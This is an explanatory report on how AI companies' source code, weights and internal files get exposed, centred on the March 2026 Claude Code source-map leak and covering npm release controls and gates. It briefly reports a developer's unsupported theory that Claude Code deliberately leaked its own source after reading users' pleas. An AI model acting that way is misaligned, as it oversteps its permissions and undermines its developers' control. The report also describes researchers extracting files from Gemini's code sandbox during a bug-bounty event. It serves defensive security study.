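# Accidental exposure of AI developers' source code, and how code and model weights are protected

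## What AI developers keep private, and how exposure differs from theft

Source code is the human-readable text that developers write to create a program. Companies that build AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, let the public use their models through apps and paid programming interfaces (APIs), but they keep their strongest models and most of their source code private. Some of this material still gets out, and the harm depends largely on what it is. Employees have stolen it, intruders have copied it, and companies have published it by mistake. Anthropic did so in March 2026, when an update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, included the tool's source code.

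### What the companies hold

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, focused on weights because a thief who copies them gets the product of everything spent on training. Building an equivalent model takes data, methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts, which engineers fix before training). The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The company's monitoring and usage limits run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy.

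Training code produces the weights, and inference code runs the finished model for customers. An outsider who gets this code has no working model, only the methods for making or running one, but those methods are valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because methods improved. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had stolen this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Stolen methods are directly useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, though a thief without these could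 still sell the methods to someone who has them.

Customers usually use a model through a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and checks its permissions. A coding agent such as Claude Code is a model plus a harness that lets it read, write and run code on a developer's behalf. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that a competitor with the harness's source code can study how the product works and improve its own product. An attacker can search the same code for gaps in the permission checks.

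The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user says anything. It is often only a few pages of plain English. Anyone who has it can copy the wording, see which requests the company worried about, and look for ones it missed.

Companies also write tools for their own staff, such as test environments, monitoring pages and assistants that search company files. An outsider who sees a tool's code can learn what the internal systems are called and how they connect. Access to the tool itself may be more useful than its code. When federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, a court filing alleged that the engineer had also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' travel, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express.

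Developers also keep credentials private. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder into a system. A credential's value depends on what it opens, which may be one test account or the entire private codebase. Unpublished documents are a looser category that includes product plans, draft announcements, research notes and staff chat. A draft announcement mostly helps competitors with their timing. Research notes can reveal the same methods as training code, in fewer words and with the reasoning behind them.

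### How large each of these is

According to Nolan, the Claude Code leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. At an average of 40 characters a line and one byte per character, that is about 20 megabytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, or learned numbers, take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and two terabytes at two bytes. Even at the smaller size, the weights are about 50,000 times larger than the source code. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, transferring the source code would take under two seconds, and transferring one terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours.

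RAND argued that the large size of model weights makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent, and limits on outgoing data rely on this. Someone is also unlikely to add a terabyte to a routine software update without noticing. Weights can still leak in other ways. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

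Code has no such protection, and ideas are even harder to protect. RAND noted that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through a chat at a party.

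Companies can store different kinds of material separately. OpenAI keeps most of its code in one large repository. Former and current staff criticized this because anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not contain the model weights or critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with stricter controls.

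### From a developer's machine to a user

Software passes through several people and machines before a customer runs it. SLSA's *Terminology*, part of an industry specification for protecting software during this process, gives standard names to most of the stages. Private material can be accidentally exposed at each one.

1. A developer edits a copy of the code on a laptop or a rented cloud machine. The same machine usually holds credentials for company systems. A developer who copies a folder to a personal account, or a coding agent that posts a file somewhere public, bypasses every later check.
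2. The developer sends the changes to a repository, which stores the source code together with its history. Someone may set a private repository to public, or save a password along with the code. Deleting the password in the next version does not help much, because the earlier version is still in the history.
3. A build turns the source into the files that computers will run. For programs written in JavaScript or a related language, this often involves a bundler, which combines and compresses many source files into a few. The bundler can also write a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original and may contain the original in full.
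4. A packaging step collects the files that will ship. If its rules are too generous, they let in a source map, a settings file or a folder of internal notes.
5. The company publishes the package to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, from which developers download released software. On a public registry, anyone can now fetch the package, including people who make a habit of looking inside new releases.
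6. The customer installs it. Every file in the package is now on a stranger's disk, whether or not the program ever uses it.

Much of the writing on supply-chain security deals with a different danger, that somebody inserts malicious code before the software reaches the user. The current version of SLSA focuses primarily on integrity (protection against tampering) and secondarily on availability. Neither covers secrecy, so a package can match its source perfectly, have a flawless record of how the company built it, and still include a file that nobody meant to ship.

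Model weights, documents and chat messages mostly don't go through this route. Developers keep them in cloud storage, publishing systems and collaboration tools, where one access setting may determine whether only staff or anyone on the internet can read them.

### Exposure, breach and insider theft

An exposure happens when material is left where outsiders can reach it without a password or a trick, although they may need to know where to look. A breach happens when an outsider gets past a barrier, for instance by logging in with a stolen key or exploiting a flaw in a server. Insider theft requires neither an exposure nor a breach, because the thief already has authorized access.

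The best-known insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew the Chinese government would benefit, and in September sentenced him to 12 months minus one day for trade-secret theft. Ding is appealing, according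 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Official definitions of a breach differ, which makes company statements hard to compare. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly survey of security incidents across all industries, counts an incident as a breach only when an unauthorized party is confirmed to have received the data, "not just potential exposure". NIST's *Privacy Breach*, a privacy-focused definition from the US standards agency, includes cases in which an outsider "potentially accesses" data. An open storage folder that nobody is known to have read is therefore a breach under NIST's definition but not under Verizon's. Anthropic described the Claude Code leak as a packaging issue and "not a security breach", which is fair if a breach means that someone broke in. Verizon's definition does not require a break-in,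 so the leak would count as a breach caused by error, because outsiders received the code.

The term "insider threat" is just as broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies it to anyone with past or present authorized access who harms the organization "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes both a spy and an engineer who ships the wrong file by mistake. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency's updated guide still covers negligence and unintentional acts. The broad definition suits security teams, which have to plan for both kinds of people, but it is less useful for working out what happened in a particular case.

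Even with careful definitions, one kind of event can lead to another. For example, an engineer at a hypothetical company writes a short script to fetch test results and pastes a cloud key into it. On Monday the engineer posts the script in a public repository, which exposes the key. On Wednesday a stranger whose software searches public code for keys finds it, logs in and copies the company's private source code. This is a breach, though in the company's records it looks like the engineer logging in as usual. If the visitor had been a contractor who left in the spring and remembered the script, the same download would be closer to insider theft. The company could truthfully say on Tuesday that no one had broken in, and if nobody had checked the login records, it might repeat this on Thursday in good faith, though it would no longer be true.

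The first half of that story requires little skill from an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a panel of 20 experts, who judged that even the weakest class of attacker in the study could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. That class is roughly one person with some professional knowledge, several days and $1,000. The ratings are judgments and not a count of real attacks, but using a working key seems unlikely to take more skill or resources.

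### What the public record can show

The public record includes only incidents that someone found and disclosed, and the odds of both vary a lot by type of incident. Thousands of strangers can open a package on a public registry, and any of them may announce what it contains. An intruder who copies a repository has good reason to keep quiet, and the company may never notice the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. Accidental publication therefore probably looks more common, relative to theft, than it is.

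In Verizon's data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, errors account for 8%, misuse of privileges by insiders for 3%, and intrusions into systems for 61%. These figures help only a little here because they cover hospitals, banks and factories as well as software firms, and by design they leave out exposures that nobody is known to have exploited. Verizon also complains of a "culture of secrecy" that often keeps the details of a case out of its data.

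Most accounts of individual cases come from a party with something at stake. For example, the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express says that an outsider who hacked into OpenAI in 2023 took details about GPT-4, while OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts may well be true, since five people familiar with the company's practices said that it had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. But the five are unnamed, and outsiders cannot check what the channels contained.

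Security firms have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic finding is good advertising. In October 2026, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described much less sensitive data: some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. Neither company has released enough information for the public to determine what was accessed.

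Court cases are better evidence because the other side can contest the claims, but they are rare, and accounts of them can differ. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding took more than 500 files, while the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Cases are also slow. Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and prosecutors brought the first indictment in March 2024, so a count of known thefts from AI companies made at the end of 2023 would have missed the case.

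## How a packaging mistake publishes source code

The Claude Code leak came from a source map, a type of debugging file. A bundler shortens variable names, deletes comments and runs thousands of lines together. When the program crashes, the error report therefore gives a position such as line 1, column 48,213, which means nothing to a person. As web.dev's *What are source maps?* explains, a source map links that position back to the original code, so a developer can quickly find the error.

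### A source map in miniature

Suppose a developer at a company that sells subscriptions writes a file called `price.ts` in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with added labels for types of data. Anthropic's developers used TypeScript for Claude Code.

```ts
// Partner price, not announced yet
export function monthlyFee(seats: number): number {
  const partnerRate = 12;
  return seats * partnerRate;
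}
```

A bundler might reduce this to one line of code, followed by a comment with the name of the map:

```js
export function monthlyFee(e){return e*12}
//# sourceMappingURL=price.js.map
```

The short version works just as well. A stranger who reads it can see that the fee is 12 per seat, but not that 12 is a special price for partners or that the company has yet to announce it. The map, a text file of labeled fields, restores all of that:

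```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["../src/price.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Partner price, not announced yet\nexport function monthlyFee(seats: number): number {\n  const partnerRate = 12;\n  return seats * partnerRate;\n}\n"],
  "names": ["seats", "partnerRate"],
  "mappings": "AACA,2BAA2BA,GAEzB,OAAOA,EAAQC"
}
```

The `sources` field lists the original files, and `names` lists variable names that the bundler replaced. The `mappings` field pairs positions in the compressed code with positions in the original. Each comma-separated group of characters encodes one pair as distances from the previous pair. `GAEzB`, for example, decodes to 3, 0, 2 and −25, which means the new position is three characters to the right in the compressed line and, in the same source file as before, two lines down and 25 characters back. This links `return` in the compressed code to `return` on the fourth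 line of `price.ts`.

`sourcesContent` holds the full text of every original file, comments included, in the same order as `sources`, so recovering the source requires no decoding. For each path in `sources`, a person creates a file with that name and copies in the matching entry from `sourcesContent`. A script of about ten lines can do this for thousands of files.

The `sourcesContent` field is optional. A map without it still reveals the names of files, folders and variables, but the debugging tool must fetch the text of each file from the location in `sources`. Some bundlers can write the map at the end of the shipped program, which leaves no separate file for anyone to notice.

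Compressed JavaScript isn't encrypted, so some developers doubted that the source map gave away much. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* quoted one who thought that anyone who really wanted the source already had it. *We Reverse-Engineered 12 Versions of Claude Code* (Kolkov, 2026) offers some evidence on this. Kolkov, a developer, had spent the weeks before the leak taking the compressed program apart to find out why it kept hanging. The program was a 12 MB file with lines of 10,000 to 25,000 characters, and the variable names changed with every release. Kolkov searched for readable fragments such as setting names, split the code at semicolons, and counted braces to work out which block each statement belonged to.

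That was enough to find a timer that should have cut off dead connections but started too late. Kolkov also wrongly concluded from it that a piece of recovery code could never run. The readable source showed that the code could run, though not during the phase when all the hangs in Kolkov's records occurred. So a patient outsider could already learn a good deal from the compressed program, but slowly and with mistakes.

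### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm on 30 or 31 March 2026. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 30 March, while most other accounts give 31 March, probably because of time zones. According to VentureBeat, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had announced the leak on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March. That was 1:23 a.m. in California, where Anthropic is based, so a release two hours earlier would have fallen on 30 March there.

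The package included a source map of 59.8 MB, about five times the size of the program file it described. Some accounts give 57 MB, which is the same size in megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's count of almost 2,000 TypeScript files and more than 512,000 lines. Most accounts agree, but the line counts may be unreliable. Kolkov found 1,884 files but only 64,464 lines, and did not explain the method. InfoQ reported about 46,000 lines for the tool's query engine, but CodePawl's *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (2026) lists the file `QueryEngine.ts` at 46K, a size in kilobytes that someone probably mistook for a number of lines.

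Shou's post linked to an archive of the files, and within hours other people had copied the code to GitHub. Kolkov reported that Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 within the day and returned users to 2.1.87. Version 2.1.89 was released by 1 April without a source map.

In a statement sent to several news outlets, Anthropic attributed the leak to "a release packaging issue caused by human error", said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. It described the material as "some internal source code". That is accurate for the company as a whole, since its models and server software stayed private, but outside accounts consistently describe the leaked code as the complete source of Claude Code, including its system prompts and unreleased features.

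On the same night as the leak, npm also carried malicious versions of axios, a software library Claude Code depends on, because of an unrelated attack. According to InfoQ, they were available between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during that time may have received them. TechSpot reported that Anthropic then steered users toward its own installer, arguing that it avoids npm's changing dependencies.

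### Whether the map held the source

Accounts differ on where the leaked source code was stored. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the map "pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage". InfoQ reported the same and identified the storage as Cloudflare's R2 service. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, a summary of a report in The Register, traces the claim to Shou. But alex000kim (2026), a developer who read and copied the code that morning, wrote that the map itself contained the full, readable source. Two other developers who wrote about the npm package, CodePawl and Kolkov, also located the source inside it.

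The map almost certainly contained the source code. At 59.8 MB, it was large enough to hold the estimated 20 MB of source, the position data and the source of outside libraries. A map with only paths and positions for a 12 MB program would probably be much smaller. The other version requires a reference to an archive, which neither Axios nor InfoQ reproduced.

It remains unclear whether Anthropic also had a public archive. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* described the archive as a second way to get the same material. VentureBeat and Ars Technica mentioned an archive only as a link in Shou's post, and whoever unpacked the map could have made it. Penligent, a security company's blog, noted that public posts gave an address on r2.dev, Cloudflare's domain for public R2 storage, but it treated the exact route as unresolved. Any Cloudflare customer can publish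 files on that domain, so the address alone doesn't identify the owner.

R2 storage stays private until its owner turns on public access. If the archive was Anthropic's, somebody had made a storage error as well as a packaging error, and withdrawing the npm package would have left the archive public. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned only the packaging error.

### What went wrong in the release

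A source map reaches npm only if the build writes it and the packaging step includes it. Most early explanations blamed the build, and in particular Bun, which Anthropic used to bundle Claude Code and had bought before the leak.

InfoQ, Kolkov and Trend Micro, a security company, all stated that Bun writes source maps by default. Next.js' *productionBrowserSourceMaps*, a manual page for a popular website framework, explains that Next.js turns maps off in production builds (the ones meant for the public) so that developers do not leak their source. Bun's default cannot fully explain the Claude Code exposure, because Kolkov examined releases from 2.1.74 onward and found no source maps before 2.1.88. If Anthropic also built the earlier releases with Bun, something must have kept the maps out of those packages and then failed to keep one out of 2.1.88.

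NodeSource and devstarsj's *Claude Code Source Code Leak* (2026) instead blamed a Bun bug, number 28001 in the project's public list. The bug was real, and robobun's proposed fix, *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (2026), shows that it affected Bun's built-in web server. When a developer used the server to serve web pages, it gave visitors access to the source maps even with development mode turned off.

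The bug in Bun does not seem to have caused the leak. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and does not publish its own code as web pages. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes a reply from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, saying that the bug concerned the web server and had "nothing to do with claude code". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also wrote that the leak was "not related to bun", according to huizhou92's *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic owns both products. But the proposed fix is good evidence for Sumner's account. It dates from 11 March, almost three weeks before the leak, and it changes only the code that serves web pages and adds a test for that code.

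npm puts the files in a project's folder into the package unless the developer narrows the selection, either by listing files to exclude in `.npmignore` or by listing files to include in the `files` setting. Trend Micro, NodeSource and huizhou92 all concluded that `.npmignore` lacked a rule excluding files with names ending in `.map`. Such a rule would normally have kept the map out, but so could several other measures. AkitaOnRails allowed that someone might have forgotten to turn off map generation. These writers inferred the cause from the contents of the package, and Anthropic's statement did not mention a missing rule.

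ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* takes its title from a post by Cherny, which is the most specific account from inside the company. Cherny also wrote that such a mistake is never an individual's fault and blamed the process, the culture or the infrastructure. The team had already improved the automation and was planning more changes. This account is consistent with the official explanation of human error, because a person can make a mistake that the process allowed.

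In the remarks that ITPro quotes, Cherny does not identify the step or say whether somebody skipped it or did it wrong, so the headlines about a forgotten step go slightly beyond the evidence. A manual step would explain why Kolkov found earlier packages without a map, because someone who does a task by hand at every release may get it right many times before making a mistake.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that someone appeared to have bypassed the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Paz was judging from outside the company. Anthropic has the release records, but it also has an interest in how the story sounds. Its denial isn't very flattering, though, because if the normal safeguards were all in use, they failed to stop a 59.8 MB debugging file from being published.

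Cherny's account could reconcile this. If the manual step was part of the normal procedure, a mistake in it would have bypassed nothing, and the procedure had no later check that caught the map. Paz made a similar point in another remark to Nolan, saying that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks that large companies usually have. Only the release records could confirm this explanation.

Some people suspected a deliberate leak. alex000kim mentioned speculation on Twitter that an insider was responsible, but thought it was probably wrong. Kolkov's stranger theory was that Claude Code had deliberately "forgotten" to disable source maps because it had read users' pleas for the source code. Kolkov had posted such a plea three days before the leak, and the theory is based on little more than that coincidence.

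### The exposure of February 2025

Anthropic had made a similar mistake 13 months earlier. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and that Anthropic then removed the software and took down the public code. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, complained at the time that the company had released the project with its entire source map. According to CodePawl, the code survived because someone recovered it from a text editor's undo history.

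CodePawl counted the 2026 leak as the third of its kind, with another in about September 2025. InfoQ repeated that the leak was "reportedly the third instance", but Axios called it the second in just over a year. CodePawl gave no version number, link or other evidence for the September leak, and Nolan mentioned only the February incident.

The count of three leaks may come from a misunderstanding. Noqta (2026) named two early releases with full source maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28, but treated them as one incident and so counted March 2026 as the second leak. Someone who counted the releases separately would get three. So would someone who included the draft announcement and other documents that Anthropic had exposed a few days before the March leak, though that exposure did not involve npm. The evidence supports two leaks of Claude Code's source through source maps, in February 2025 and March 2026,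 while a third is possible but unproven.

### Files that a build step added to Gemini's sandbox

A build can also add private files automatically, even when no one forgets a rule or a manual step. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes such a case at Google. Gemini, Google's AI assistant, could run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep that code away from Google's other systems. Google invited Carta and another researcher, Justin Gardner, to a 2024 event in Las Vegas where outsiders looked for security flaws in its AI products, and gave them early access to a new version of Gemini.

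Gemini's web page let the researchers replace the Python code with their own. They ran a short program that listed the files inside the sandbox, without trying to break out of it, and found a 579 MB program file. The sandbox had no connection to the outside network, and it froze when they printed the whole file at once. So they printed it as text in roughly 58 pieces of 10 MB and joined the pieces on their own computer.

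An unpacking tool then produced a folder called `google3`, the name of Google's internal repository. It contained Python code for running users' programs and for calling services such as Google Flights. Part of the code seemed designed to detect attempts to copy it, so the researchers thought they had found a serious leak. But Google's security team had approved that code for public exposure well before launch.

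The files Google released by mistake were proto files, which define the structure of the messages that systems send to one another, including the name and type of each piece of data. One described the categories Google uses to classify user data, and others covered credentials and permissions. The files contained no user data, but they showed outsiders part of how Google's internal systems fit together. According to Carta, Google treats these files as highly confidential.

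Carta traced the proto files to an automated build step that added them whenever it detected that a program might need the security definitions to enforce Google's internal rules. The step added them to the sandbox program, which didn't need them.

Carta runs a security business and has a reason to make the find sound dramatic. The article's title refers to leaked source code, but Carta acknowledges in the text that Google had cleared the Python code. The explanation of the build step is more credible because the researchers worked through the findings with Google's security team during the event. Carta also wrote that the team had thoroughly reviewed and approved the sandbox's contents, but didn't explain how the review missed the proto files. The reviewers may have checked the code before the automated build step added those files.

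## Checks on what a release contains

npm uses fixed rules to choose the files in a package. According to npm's *package.json*, the manual page for the settings file that every package needs, that file, the README and the license always go in. The `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, never does. Source maps are on neither list, so the developer's own settings decide whether they ship.

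Those settings are the `files` list of what to include and the `.npmignore` list of what to exclude. If a project has no `.npmignore`, npm instead uses `.gitignore`, which lists the files that developers keep out of the repository. Adding an `.npmignore` can therefore expose private files by accident. Suppose a team's `.gitignore` has been keeping a folder of private notes out of its packages. If someone adds an `.npmignore` to exclude one more file, npm stops using `.gitignore`, and the next release includes the notes.

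npm's *Developers*, a guide for people who publish packages, warns that "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default". It also suggests that choosing which files to allow is sometimes easier than maintaining a list of files to block.

### One package under four rules

Suppose the company with the `price.ts` file has five files in its project folder: `package.json`, `README.md`, the compressed program `dist/price.js`, the original `src/price.ts`, and `notes/launch.md`, a plan for announcing the partner price. It wants to publish only the first three. Later, a developer turns on source maps to track down a bug, and the build starts writing a sixth file, `dist/price.js.map`.

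| Rule | Published at first | Published once the build writes a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | All five files | All six files |
| `.npmignore` lists `src/` and `notes/` | The three intended files | The three intended files and the map |
| `files` lists `dist/` | The three intended files | The three intended files and the map |
| `files` lists `dist/price.js` | The three intended files | The three intended files |

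An exclusion list keeps out only the files that somebody thought to name. A list of permitted files also keeps out new kinds of file, but only if it is specific. For example, permitting the whole `dist/` folder lets in whatever the build puts there.

After the Claude Code leak, many writers recommended adding `*.map` to `.npmignore`. That would fix the second rule in the table but not necessarily the third, because an `.npmignore` in the project's top folder does not override `files`. The developer would have to put the `.npmignore` inside `dist/`, or change the `files` entry to `dist/*.js`, which matches the program but not the map.

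Both kinds of list go out of date, but developers are more likely to catch a mistake in a list of permitted files. If they forget to permit a file that the program needs, the program breaks, and anyone who tries installing the package before release, as npm advises, will probably notice. The program still works if they forget to exclude a private file, so an outsider may be the first to notice. Neither list helps if the bundler writes the map inside `price.js`, because the file names stay the same.

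### An automatic release gate

InfoQ recommended running `npm pack --dry-run` before publishing, which prints the list of files that npm would include. This works if somebody remembers to do it, and reads the list, at every release. A release gate runs the checks automatically and stops the release if one fails. A simple version could work like this:

1. Build the program from a fresh copy of the repository.
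2. Run `npm pack`, which makes the package archive without publishing it.
3. List every file in the archive with its size.
4. Stop if the archive contains a file that is not on an approved list.
5. Stop if it contains a forbidden type of file, such as `.map`, or a program file with a source map inside it.
6. Stop if the unpacked files are more than 20% larger in total than those in the previous release.
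7. Ask a second person to look through the list and approve the release.
8. Publish the same archive.

The 20% limit is only an example. If it is too strict, harmless releases will exceed it so often that people will get used to overriding it.

The gate should check the finished archive. If a project has a `prepare` script, npm runs it before publishing, and the script may rebuild the program. A check of the folder before that point can miss files the script adds, as may have happened with Gemini's sandbox. The team should then publish the archive it checked, because publishing from the folder would run the script again.

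The approved list, the ban on `.map` files and the size limit would each have stopped the release of Claude Code version 2.1.88. Kolkov found no source maps in the earlier packages, so an approved list based on those packages would not have included one. The program file was about 12 MB, so if the package contained little else, the 59.8 MB map made the package about six times its usual size. A second person would probably have caught the map if they had read the file list rather than approving the release out of habit.

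Building from a fresh copy, which npm suggests as a way to keep private files out of a package, would not have helped. It keeps out notes that a developer has left in a folder, but not a source map if the build itself writes one. Ordinary software tests would also have passed, because a source map doesn't change how the program runs.

NodeSource estimated that looking inside the archive takes about 10 seconds. It concluded that Anthropic had skipped this check and three other easy precautions, though only Anthropic's release records could confirm that.

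### Keeping source maps without shipping them

Developers need source maps to make sense of crash reports. Instead of turning them off altogether, a team can have the build write each map as a separate file, leave out the comment that links the program to it, and move the map to private storage before packaging starts. The team labels the map with the version number of the release.

When a customer's copy of version 1.4.0 crashes, a tool inside the company looks up the error in the map for that version, so the customer never needs the map.

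The map has to come from the same build as the program, because even a small change can shift the columns. The company therefore needs to keep a map for every version that people still use. If the maps contain the original text, their storage holds the source code of all those versions, and a wrong access setting could expose more code than a single bad package would.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

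npm has other release controls that deal with who published a package. Traditionally, an automated release used a long-lived token, and anyone who stole the token could publish packages until somebody revoked it. Trusted publishing removes the need for that token. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, announced its general release in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

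A developer tells npm which repository and which workflow (a script that a service such as GitHub runs automatically) may publish a package. When the workflow runs on GitHub, it receives a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

If the repository and the package are both public, npm also generates a provenance record. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes the record as a signed link to the package's source code and build instructions, stored in a public log. Users can check the record to see where the package came from and how the developer built it.

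Neither control would have stopped the Claude Code leak. With trusted publishing, npm would have confirmed that the release came from Anthropic's approved workflow and published it with the source map included. A provenance record would have shown that Anthropic built the package. npm warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. Provenance also doesn't guarantee that the package's contents should be public.

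Anthropic could not have generated a provenance record from a private repository anyway. GitHub's *Publishing with npm provenance from private source repositories is no longer supported* (2023) announced this restriction, explaining that npm would check the linked source whenever someone viewed the record. A company with a private repository can still use trusted publishing, but its packages get no provenance record, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*.

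Trusted publishing could still help indirectly, because it encourages a team to send its releases through one automated workflow, where the team can add a release gate. The team can also set npm to reject traditional tokens for the package. But a developer who logs in with two-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code) may still be able to publish by hand and bypass the gate.

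A package can have a valid provenance record and still come from an attacker. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reported that npm had identified trusted repositories by name and ignored their permanent ID numbers. If a developer renamed or deleted a repository, an attacker could sometimes register the old name and publish new versions of the package, with a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository. GitHub said in October that trusted-publishing settings now expire after 48 hours if nobody has validated them, and that npm ties a setting to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release. GitHub did not say whether this also covers settings that developers had already used. The researchers who found the flaw did not know whether anyone had exploited it.

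### npm's changes in 2026

Staged publishing is the change most relevant to accidental leaks. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the feature's general release on 22 May, about seven weeks after the Claude Code leak. The developer or an automated workflow sends the finished archive to a queue, and nobody can install it from npm until a maintainer (someone in charge of the package) approves it with two-factor authentication. Maintainers can also download the queued archive and inspect it. This gives a team a ready-made way to do the last two steps of the release gate.

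npm does not make the maintainer open the archive, however, and its published rules don't require a different person from the one who submitted it. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a way to approve up to 100 packages at once with a single two-factor check, which is convenient but makes it easier to approve something unread. Staging a completely new package also creates a public placeholder under its name, which could reveal an unannounced product.

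nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes how one open-source JavaScript project uses the feature. Its release process has three phases: draft, validate and finalize. In the draft phase, an automated workflow works out the version number, runs the tests, stages the package and prepares the release notes. The workflow can then end, so no machine sits idle while a person decides whether to release the package.

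In July, npm began scanning new packages before anyone could install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) put the typical delay at about five minutes. The scan looks for malware, so it would probably let through a source map of a company's own code. A publisher who spots a mistake during the delay can't withdraw the version until the package becomes available, because npm's command for doing so doesn't work before then.

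GitHub has also begun to limit the tokens that let automated systems publish without two-factor authentication. In September, it introduced tokens that can submit a package for approval but can't publish it directly (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027. Automated releases will then have to use trusted publishing or wait for a maintainer's approval. Trusted publishing can still publish a package directly unless the team restricts it to staging.

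GitHub's overview of the year's changes (2026) presents them as defenses against supply-chain attacks, and most have little to do with accidental leaks. For example, npm now freezes important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, and version 12 of its software blocks installation scripts unless the user allows them. Staged publishing helps against both attacks and accidents because a person must approve a release before it becomes public, but teams have to opt in. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) quoted a security researcher who urged everyone publishing to npm to turn it on that day, and developers who doubted that enough maintainers would. In August, InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) described adoption of staged and trusted publishing as uneven.

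### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has not publicly said which checks it added after the leak. In the remarks ITPro quoted, neither the company's spokesperson nor Cherny said whether Anthropic now uses a list of permitted files, blocks source maps automatically or requires a second person to approve each release.

Anthropic changed the contents of the npm package soon afterwards. Claude Code had previously run from bundled JavaScript, but since version 2.1.113, released on 17 April, the npm package has fetched a native binary, a program file built for a particular type of computer (Anthropic, *Changelog*, 2026). In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) explained that the standalone installer already used this binary and that npm now matched it. It did not present the change as a response to the leak.

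The switch to a binary doesn't prevent the same mistake, because a packaging step can include a source map with a binary as easily as with JavaScript. Anthropic now supplies the binaries in separate packages for different types of computer, so it has more packages to check at each release. Outsiders can download these packages and look for source maps, but if they find none, they can't tell whether an automatic check or a careful employee was the reason.

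## Storage, publishing systems and links left open

A company can also expose files through its cloud storage and publishing systems without releasing any software. Some systems make every file public unless somebody restricts it. Others let an employee grant access that is too broad or lasts too long, or make a page visible to anyone who has its address.

### Files that were public by default

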